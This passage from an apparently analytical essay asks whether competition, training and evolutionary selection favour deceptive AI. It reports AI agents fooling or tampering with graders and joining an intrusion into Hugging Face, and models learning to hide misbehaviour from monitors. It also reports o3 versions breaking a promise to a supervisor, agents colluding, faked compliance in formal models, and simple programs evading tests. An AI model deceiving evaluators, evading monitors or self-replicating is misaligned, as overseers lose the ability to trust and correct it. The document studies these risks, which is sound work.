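Liability also fails to deter companies enough when the harm they could cause exceeds their assets. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would rationally refuse to spend $6 billion to remove the risk.

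### When competition rewards safety

Competition rewards safety when people can see the harm, trace it to a product, and make the buyer or the seller bear the cost. The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose skipping some safety work would save a company $5 a month per customer but cause $10 of harm. If people notice 80% of the harm, can trace 80% of what they notice, and 80% of what they trace falls on the customer or the company, then skipping the work costs the company 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $10, or $5.12, in compensation and lost sales. That is slightly more than the saving, so the company will do the work. If people can trace only half of what they notice, the cost falls to $3.20 and the company will skip the work, even though the harm is still twice the saving.

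A plane crash meets all three conditions, which is why aviation is a favourable example. Coal smoke falls short mainly because its harm is hard to trace. Catastrophic damage from an AI would be visible enough, but most of the victims would be neither the AI's buyers nor its sellers, and people might not get a second chance to apply what they had learned.

For that kind of harm, much depends on whether companies will voluntarily hold back a dangerous model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit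 first.

AI companies do sometimes give up speed for safety without a court order. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing one kind of training after a series of incidents earlier in the year. The delays so far have been temporary, however, and a company that withheld its best model for years would give its rivals years to win over its customers. Limits on the whole industry would remove that disadvantage, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised a proposal for such limits by the company's chief scientist.

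Holding a model back would also change who does the selecting. Some of the people Mills interviewed would like companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell only particular products based on them. Anthropic objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A company's researchers would still use the model, and might well use it to build the next one. They would choose which of its traits to pass on, and neither customers nor regulators without access to the company's systems would have a chance to reject those traits.

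## What models and experiments say about selection for deception

A company's researchers can choose which of a model's traits to pass on, but only from those they can see. If a deceptive model looks better than an honest one, researchers and customers may both favour it without meaning to. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this kind of selection, and others have measured something like it in AI training.

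In 2023, Tyler Cowen complained on Marginal Revolution that Hendrycks's argument lacked a formal model, and he named two effects that such a model should include. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people might want ruthless assistants, but Cowen said he did not look for ruthlessness in the people he hired. The second is that people can set terms for AIs, as employers do in contracts. AIs that did no useful work would lose investment and therefore spread less.

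Both effects favour useful AI, but they favour honest AI only as far as people can tell what they are getting.

### Harris's tree of programs

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, includes the first of Cowen's effects in his 2026 model, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's successors get.

Harris represents the possible AI programs as a tree that branches forever and never rejoins. Biologists often treat evolution as a series of small, roughly reversible mutations, but Harris thinks this is wrong for AI because a system could design a successor that has little in common with it. A line of descent is also very unlikely to return to an earlier program, since the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

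Each generation has two steps. People first multiply the computing power behind each program by that program's fitness. The program's own designs then determine how its successors divide the result. Suppose a program runs on one unit of computing power, has a fitness of 3, and designs successor A two-thirds of the time and successor B one-third of the time. The next generation will contain two units of A and one of B. In symbols,

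y(t + 1) = QFy(t)

where y lists the computing power behind each program, F contains the fitnesses and Q contains the probabilities of each design. People control F but not Q.

A lineage grows in each generation by the average fitness of its members. To find its long-run growth, one multiplies these averages together and takes the root that corresponds to the number of generations. Harris calls the result the *lineage exponent*:

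g = lim (computing power after t generations)^(1/t)

For example, suppose one lineage's fitness alternates between 3 and 1, while another's is always 2, so both have an average fitness of 2. After one generation the first is ahead, by 3 units to 2, and a company that compared them then would choose it. But after two generations the first has 3 × 1 = 3 units and the second has 2 × 2 = 4. After twenty, the first has about 59,000 and the second about 1,049,000, so the first lineage's share has fallen to 5%. Its lineage exponent is √3, or about 1.73, against 2 for the steady lineage.

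A program's lineage exponent depends on what its descendants could become, so one design choice can determine a lineage's long-run success. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Descendants of the fitter first successor can approach a fitness of 2, but descendants of the other can never exceed 1, whatever design choices follow, so their share of the population falls toward zero.

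### When capability and deception both evolve

Fitness need not rise in this model, as the earlier example of a single chain of worsening programs showed. Harris therefore adds the assumption that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach, but average fitness can still go up and down indefinitely.

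A stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and will only ever produce more copies like itself. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness will converge to the highest reachable value, and nearly all the computing power will go to programs with fitness close to that value.

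This is because locked copies keep all their growth. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Even the best unlocked programs pass at least a tenth of their growth to locked copies, so unlocked lines can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked program with a fitness of 1.9 will eventually outgrow all of them, and a locked program with a fitness of 1.99 will outgrow that one. The argument fails if fitness has no limit, because a new program could always appear that was fit enough to outnumber the locked copies and also produced many bad successors.

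Harris then divides fitness into a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. He assumes that total fitness is the sum of the two, and that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges to programs with both contributions at their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only programs with the maximum of each reach a total fitness of 12.

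This result depends heavily on deception adding to fitness. Suppose that an undetected deception gains an AI 2 units of fitness, but people cut its fitness by 10 if they detect it. Deception will then raise fitness on average only if the chance of detection is below one in six. The same mathematics can cover this case if deception's contribution is counted after subtracting the penalties. If every deceptive strategy lost more than it gained, evolution would favour honesty. Harris has shown that evaluators will select for deception if fooling them adds to fitness overall, but experiments are needed to find out how often they can be fooled.

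The result also describes the very long run. In the example, a fully deceptive program has a 20% advantage over an equally capable honest one. If one program in a thousand were fully deceptive at the start, such programs would take 38 generations to match the honest ones in number. If deception added only 0.1 to fitness, they would take almost 700 generations.

A population with high average fitness could still be dangerous. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness, and no program can do unlimited damage, then average usefulness converges along with fitness. But if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, even a tiny harmful fraction would matter, and a population of a million programs that was 99.999% harmless would still contain ten harmful ones.

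### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. An AI could still exploit flaws in the test (*reward hacking*), but it would gain nothing by learning to deceive people.

This would work best where a machine can check the result completely. For example, persuasive wording can't get a bad proof past a program that checks mathematical proofs. But people also want AI to give good advice, write clearly and admit uncertainty, and no one has a complete automatic test for these. If developers selected only for what machines could check, they would stop rewarding deception, but they would also stop rewarding much of what makes an assistant useful.

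AI agents can also target automatic graders. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents each had a cybersecurity task. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, though some agents refused or held back. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. An AI that becomes good at fooling software may not have learned to fool people, but skills such as hiding its tracks would help with both. Harris's remedy may therefore strengthen one reason for deception to spread even as it removes another.

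*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone, by inheriting what their members learn, and by generating and testing many variants of themselves. The last kind adapts fastest when learning works well. But if its members test variants against the wrong target, testing more of them leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

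Harris admits his model is extremely simplified. AIs in it can't communicate, form coalitions, or change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people. The tree also rules out merging programs or reusing parts of old ones. This is a serious omission because a deceptive trait could spread between lineages when companies copy each other's features. Locking is more realistic, since companies keep the files of old models. But a locked copy's fitness stays constant in the model, whereas an old chatbot loses users as their expectations rise.

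### Models in which people reward help

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is closer to Cowen's second effect, that people can set terms for AIs. In its model, each copy of an AI can either spend everything it earns on making more copies or give up part of its earnings to do something useful for people. Lo is a finance professor at MIT, and the model resembles an investor's reasons for buying insurance. Helping people slows a lineage's growth, so it might seem bound to disappear.

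Helpfulness can survive because copies of the same AI share weights and equipment, so a single failure can hit them all at once. If people then restore the copies that have been helpful, a helpful lineage will recover better. Benefits to humanity in general would not have this effect, because AIs that did nothing to help would share them.

Let p be the chance of such a failure in each generation and c the share of its earnings that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Finally, let k be the AI's ability to recover by itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If people offer no other reward, natural selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is

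f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and never more than 100%. With a 2% chance of failure, a 10% cost of helping and AIs that can't recover alone, the formula gives:

| People's accuracy (s) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% |

Even with perfect accuracy, helpful behaviour would disappear if the AIs could recover by themselves about a fifth as well as people could restore them, because being restored by people would then be worth less to them.

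Rewards in normal times work much better. If people gave a helpful copy a bonus, B, measured as a fraction of its normal growth, selection would favour helping all the time once (2s − 1)B was at least c. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, a bonus of 12.5% would be enough. This supports Cowen's view that the terms people offer can change what evolves. But the result depends heavily on people identifying who has helped them, which a deceptive AI would make difficult.

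Lo and Zhao consider deception directly when they ask what happens if people punish unhelpful AIs by restricting their growth. An AI can be openly self-directed, genuinely comply, or pay a cost to appear compliant. Suppose that genuine compliance costs 10% of growth and faking it costs 12%. Inspectors misjudge 5% of the openly self-directed and genuinely compliant AIs, but never catch the fakers. As a percentage of unrestricted growth, the three types then grow as follows:

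| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.3% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 71.5% | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| 60% | 43.0% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that genuinely comply grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 11% and 44%. AIs that ignore people grow fastest below that range, and AIs that fake compliance grow fastest above it, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake but never punish the fakers. If faking slowed an AI's growth less than complying, no penalty would make compliance best. The model also includes AIs that escape human control but grow more slowly as a result, and these likewise limit how severe a useful penalty can be.

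The assumption that inspectors never catch a faker is pessimistic. If they sometimes did, stronger penalties would hurt fakers too, and the useful range would widen. The model still gives developers a good reason to improve inspections before increasing penalties.

Lo and Zhao warn that selection could favour some helpful behaviour but too little for humanity to survive. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, only 52% produced AIs that became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Outcomes differed because failures happened at different times. Lo and Zhao chose the numbers in the simulations for illustration, so 52% is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

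### Keeping rules as often as people reward them

Brennan and colleagues use a similar idea to explain how selection could preserve rule-keeping in an AI that also has tasks to finish. Suppose that in 80% of generations the environment rewards copies that finish a task, and in the other 20% it rewards those that keep a rule instead. Within each generation, the same choice succeeds for every copy, and copies that make the other choice leave no successors.

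An individual copy does best by always finishing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage in which every copy always finished the task would die out the first time the environment rewarded rule-keeping, so it would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% keep the rules, even though a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average.

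This result counts against Hendrycks's conclusion, because competition preserves good conduct that brings no benefit on most occasions. But it depends on the assumption that failure eliminates a copy. Companies usually correct a model that misbehaves and go on selling it, so a lineage that always put the task first might survive. Brennan and colleagues accept that the best division can change when failure is less severe.

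The result also applies to bad conduct. If people never rewarded rule-breaking, the best lineage would never break the rule. But if they mistakenly rewarded a deceptive answer in 5% of generations and an honest one in the rest, the best lineage would deceive 5% of the time.

An AI can acquire the right proportions by learning from people's rewards, which Brennan and colleagues call *socialization*. Later training can undo this, though long experience protects against a complete reversal much better than against occasional violations. Suppose an AI chooses according to a simple count of past rewards, and has seen people reward rule-keeping 900 times and finishing the task 100 times. Its chance of breaking the rule would be 10%. After 100 further rewards for the task alone, that chance would rise to 18%, but it would take 800 to make the AI as likely to break the rule as to keep it.

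### Selection inside training

Experiments on deception mostly concern the training of individual models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the developers wanted that behaviour.

Penalties can select for concealment. In a 2025 experiment cited by Brennan and colleagues, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

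*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with monitors, which are programs that look for cheating during training. Penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. The researchers instead send whatever the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, but they suggest that developers can remove a trait without rewarding its better-hidden forms.

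In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether training makes a model try to please its grader. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help act alike whenever the grader rewards helping. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. They taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

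In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts for each figure:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
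| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more dishonest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would score well, but more honest when it believed honesty would. Training had made its honesty depend on what it believed the grader would reward. This is close to the trait that worries Harris, since such a model will be honest only while it thinks its evaluators reward honesty and can tell it from dishonesty.

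Højmark and colleagues also checked that the late version hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. They taught models that different authorities preferred different styles of code. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. Their summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a model trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader much more strongly than the original model did. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, shifted toward the grader far less.

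The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it during a course with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives models before release, so they show what training for capability can produce rather than how the released o3 behaves.

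The variety of training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. For example, suppose an AI is trained on 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are split evenly among ten kinds, a trick that works on one kind can earn rewards 100 times. If they are split evenly among 500 kinds, it can earn rewards only twice. A general habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards on all 1,000 tasks in both cases.

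But wanting to do the task well is also a general strategy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is "far from certain" that training will produce models that seek reward or something similar, because good motives can earn almost as much reward. Developers can help good motives compete by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to disobey. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This would help researchers test such arguments.

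Developers can also select for honesty. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved their behaviour in several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with an open model and found that the training also made it harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. These results suggest that reinforcement learning has no fixed tendency towards deception, because it strengthens whatever scores well, including honesty if the grader can recognise it.

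### Drift after training

An AI agent can also change after training if it keeps a record of what has worked. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents maths problems and a choice between using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 points from their score, and reasoning without it, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore gave a higher expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

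The researchers had trained one agent to use the tool. After the agent did up to five easy problems, whose results stayed in its prompt, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them from 59% to 45%. Its weights had not changed. It had applied a lesson from the easy problems to the hard ones, which is a failure of judgement but not deception.

A second experiment is closer to Hendrycks's worry about groups of AIs. Eight agents chose whether to collude and could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. When four colluders were enough, agents without special training colluded 77% of the time. Two kinds of training against collusion at first lowered the rate to 57% and 36%, but both rates rose over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When six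 or eight colluders were needed, early failures discouraged collusion.

Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping process, which fits the two outcomes. A colluder gains on average only if the attempt succeeds more than half the time, so early success encourages more collusion and early failure discourages it. The experiment shows that bad conduct can spread between agents by imitation, without anyone making new copies of them. But three rounds are too few to show what would happen in the long run, and the researchers chose the rewards that made collusion worthwhile.

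### From one training run to a population of models

A training run adjusts one model rather than selecting among a population of competing AI systems. OpenAI produced the late version of o3 by continuing to adjust the same weights, and a grader determined which of the model's many competing tendencies became stronger. In a market, whole models compete, and customers and companies decide which ones to keep, copy and build on.

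*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the two by treating the training recipe as the thing that companies inherit and select. Recipes that produce more successful models become more common, and so do the traits they tend to produce. According to the paper, this selection can go wrong if a recipe improves a model's score while making the model worse at the job people want it to do.

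In the Price equation, training belongs mostly to the transmission term, and customers' and companies' choices to the selection term. Experiments on training can therefore show how often deception arises in new models, but not whether deceptive models will spread.

Deception could still remain common in a market that selects against it if training often makes models deceptive. Suppose companies retrain or drop many of the deceptive models they find, as Boudry expects, and so build half as many successors from each deceptive model as from each honest one. Suppose also that all successors of deceptive models are deceptive, and that training makes 20% of the successors of honest models deceptive. If all models are honest at first, the deceptive share will rise until it settles at 40%. In each later generation, selection cuts the share from 40% to 25%, and training brings it back to 40%. If training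 made only 5% of honest models' successors deceptive, the share would settle at 10%.

Sometimes the same people select models both in training and in the market. When OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, users' approval shaped both the model and its popularity. We can learn the most about markets from training experiments in such cases, because a trait that fools the grader will also attract customers. A model that deceives an automatic code checker has no such advantage, because customers will find out when the code fails.

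## Whether AI systems can copy themselves with inherited changes

When a model's code fails, customers can drop the model and developers can build the next one differently. Blind selection could act on AI only if systems reproduced and passed on their differences without anyone making such choices. Very small programs have done this since the early 1990s in simulated worlds that people built. Large AI models have so far met only some of these conditions.

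### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Computer viruses and worms could already reproduce, but in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray considered them unlikely to evolve because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. He therefore gave Tierra a language with only 32 instructions, in which random changes were less likely to break a program. Ray also simulated the computer for safety, because programs that evolved on real machines might become worms that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs could run only on the simulated computer.

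Ray wrote one ancestor program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and released it into a memory with room for about 750 programs of that size. Random errors introduced variation. Ray set no target, but *Evolving Parallel Computation* explains that selection favoured short programs because all programs got roughly equal processing time and short ones take less time to copy. The smallest program that could still copy itself unaided had 22 instructions. It reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. The ancestor was only 3.6 times as long, so the smaller program must also have needed fewer steps to copy each instruction.

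Tierra's programs could run each other's code but not write to each other's memory. Some very short programs evolved, unplanned, as parasites that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some programs then became immune, and that new parasites evolved that got around the immunity. Other programs used the parasites' activity to reproduce themselves and drove the parasites extinct. The descendants of these programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

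Tierra supports the claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that selfish behaviour can arise in an ecosystem without anyone designing it. But Tierra's rules let programs use each other's code without giving anything in return. Its populations became efficient fastest when a mutation affected about one program in four per generation, and they sometimes died out at higher rates.

### Avida and a test that organisms evaded

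Tierra inspired researchers at the California Institute of Technology to create a similar system, Avida, in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Avida's programs also descend from an ancestor that a person wrote, but they can get extra processing time by performing calculations. Avida is partly an ecosystem and partly a breeding programme, since the programs copy themselves but people decide which calculations to reward.

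*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Charles Ofria's attempt to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system measured each mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so fast mutants passed the test.

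Ofria then varied the inputs. Certain tasks made the organisms reproduce faster, and they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria solved this by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

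This is good evidence that imperfect control can select for evasion, as antibiotics select for resistance. The organisms evaded the test even though they were far too simple to understand that they were in one. They could do so only because they already reproduced in large numbers and passed on random changes, which AI models do not yet do.

### Self-copying from random programs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying could arise without a hand-written ancestor. The researchers filled a simulated world with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. In each round, they joined the strings in pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the halves. The researchers rewarded no behavior, but a string that happened to write itself over its partner left two copies of itself. In 40% of 1,000 runs, such strings took over within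 16,000 rounds.

Self-copiers took over about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, corrected this conclusion using a detector that could find a self-copier before it had spread. In the original system, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. It took about 29 million purely random strings to find one, but only 450,000 random strings when half the characters were working instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copier, though a self-copier can't spread without it.

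Even a working self-copier often fails to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single hand-written one among random strings, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, since other programs could overwrite it before it had made many copies. In another very simple programming language, no self-copier arose and took over even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread readily. The shortest one the researchers could write had 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and both were much longer than the self-copiers that arose in other languages. Each additional character that must have one particular value out of 256 makes a self-copier 256 times less likely to arise by chance. A language model is too large to arise this way, but it doesn't need to, because people already build them.

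Researchers have since added problems for such programs to solve. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave random programs polynomials to calculate. Programs that answered correctly got more encounters with others, but they still had to copy themselves during an encounter. Copying and calculating evolved together. The first successful self-copiers used their whole length for copying, and as they spread, fewer programs solved problems. They were later replaced by more compact self-copiers, which had room left for calculation. The experiment did not directly reward compactness, but mutations broke compact programs less often, and adding the problems made compact programs spread sooner.

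The researchers also set up the experiment so that long calculations reduced a program's chance of an encounter. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to tell tests from encounters and to stop early when tested. They used a number that was always zero in encounters but usually not in tests. Unlike Ofria's organisms, they still did what the test required. In a separate comparison, populations solved more of the hard problems when the system did the copying for them. If this also holds for AI, developers who want capable systems have little reason to let them copy themselves.

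Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, studied theft between programs. Each program received 24 units of energy a round, used one unit per instruction, and could steal from its partner, but a fifth of any stolen energy was lost. If copying uses 11 units and each theft removes 10 from the partner, two honest programs each finish the round 13 units ahead. A thief with an honest partner finishes 21 ahead and leaves the partner 3 ahead, while two thieves each finish 11 ahead. A program therefore always gains more energy that round by stealing, yet thieves stayed in the minority. According to the researchers, theft drains the energy both partners need to finish copying, while honest programs build up reserves that make them faster in later encounters.

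This result is only limited evidence against the view that selfishness is the default in an ecosystem. The "cooperative" programs still reproduced by overwriting their partners, so they were selfish in the evolutionary sense. The outcome also depended on how reproduction worked. In a simpler model, thieves took over when energy from the latest encounter determined which programs reproduced, but honest programs won when reproduction came before the encounter. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations in which programs met only their neighbours did better than randomly mixed ones, which remained simple and short of energy.

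### Language models that reproduce

In November 2026, Arend Hintze applied the same approach to language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze 2026) compares five ways a model could reproduce. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, in an isolated environment that supplied the computing power.

| What the offspring inherits | Source of changes | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
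|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's exact weights | None | Copying a file | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| A text with instructions for building and training the offspring | Errors when the parent writes out the text | Training a small model | Evolves, while parts that selection ignores drift |
| Weights with random changes | The program that copies them | Copying a file | Dies out, stops changing, or improves slightly and stalls |
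| The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in the text | Days on a powerful chip | Copies the text almost exactly but loses much of the knowledge |
| The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One round of fine-tuning | Not tested |

Inheritance through a text worked, but most errors left the offspring unable to reproduce. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations. Of these 60, 43 were exact copies, and none of the other 17 could reproduce. Changes were passed on only when Hintze added passages that the offspring copied but did not use. One offspring had an altered word in such a passage and passed the change on to all 20 of its own offspring.

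Selection could still improve a poor copier. Hintze started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that made exact copies of its text only 5.5% of the time. In the next few generations, as few as seven of the 100 could reproduce. After 16 generations, the survivors made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time, thanks to two mutations that changed how their offspring trained.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they could be produced. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out a generation later. A variant that is quick to produce can therefore have a long-run fitness of zero if its descendants cannot reproduce.

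Other experiments followed single lineages to see what they kept. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection acted on the controller's score, and it played perfectly after 107 generations. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect its reproduction. After 300 generations, 26 of the lines containing these facts had changed, and the model answered only 84 of the questions about them correctly.

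This matters for the suggestion that feral AI might stay docile because people bred its ancestors to be docile. Docility could gradually disappear once nobody selected for it, even if it did not put a system at a disadvantage. The facts changed at a rate of about 0.1% per line per generation, and at that rate half would have changed after roughly 700 generations. A real model's docility is probably not stored in one place, so it could decay much faster or more slowly than that.

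### Why exact copying wins

Hintze's experiments with changing weights show why easy copying and evolution are hard to combine. Random changes affected both the program that did the copying and the part that played the game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The average score of those that could reproduce rose from 50% to at most 60%, and most populations died out at the highest rate.

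Twelve populations at that rate survived because a mutation in each disabled the instruction that altered the weights, after which the models made perfect copies of themselves. Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

Suppose changes break 10% of one line's offspring, while another line copies itself exactly. If the two are otherwise equal, the exact line grows 11% faster per generation and outnumbers the other by almost 200 to one after 50 generations. The changeable line might later have found a large improvement, but that possibility doesn't help it grow now. Living things never lose all their variation this way because they can't copy their genes perfectly. Software can be copied perfectly, so a far-future civilisation that copied itself without error might stop evolving.

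Exact copies of a single model cannot evolve, but different models that copied themselves exactly would still compete. If one of ten such models doubled every month and the others every two months, the faster model would make up 88% of all copies after a year. Selection would act on differences that people had created, and it would end once one model had displaced the rest, unless people kept adding new ones.

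### The cost of reproducing a real model

Hintze also tested reproduction by teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models that companies have trained on general text. The offspring began with random weights and learned from 2 billion tokens, or pieces of words, produced by the parent. This took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. The offspring learned to write out the inherited text almost perfectly, but on seven standard tests it kept only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. If the parent scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the offspring would score about 35%.

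The experiment covered only one generation, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept one-third of its parent's advantage, the third generation would keep less than 4% of the original's. More training would help, but Hintze estimates that making a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B also could not have started the process by itself. Seven of the larger models Hintze tested could write a working ancestor, but the smallest of those seven was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

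Because of these costs, large models are unlikely to evolve soon by training their offspring from scratch. The costs are weak evidence about whether models could evolve by copying their weights and fine-tuning the copies, the one method in the comparison that Hintze did not test. The many adapted models on Hugging Face show that fine-tuning usually leaves a model working, and it costs far less than training a new one. People currently choose which models to fine-tune and which texts to use. An AI that made those choices itself could reproduce cheaply and produce useful variation.

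Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what the parent had acquired. But Lewontin's conditions don't specify how inheritance works. If some of the modified copies reproduced more than others and passed on their modifications, selection would still act on them.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI systems could copy themselves to other machines. Müller and colleagues accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Systems that can do this don't need a person to copy them, but they produce no new variation if every copy is identical.

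### Prompts and personas

An AI agent includes prompts, memories and tools as well as model weights. Two copies of the same model can behave differently if these other parts differ, and they are small text files or programs that people and agents can easily change. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved through changes to the code around a language model that stayed the same. An agent can therefore pass on changes even when its weights are copied exactly.

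Users already copy prompts from one chatbot to another. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot personas that seemed to spread this way. Some users became attached to a persona and posted prompts, often written with the chatbot's help, that would bring out a similar one in other people's conversations. If this works as described, the persona reproduces like a chain letter. Copying it takes almost no effort and requires no access to anyone's servers, because people do the copying.

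The evidence that such personas evolve is weak. Lopez relied largely on what users had chosen to post. Those posts can show that people shared these prompts, but not how often the prompts worked, whether altered versions passed on their changes, or whether those changes made some versions spread faster.

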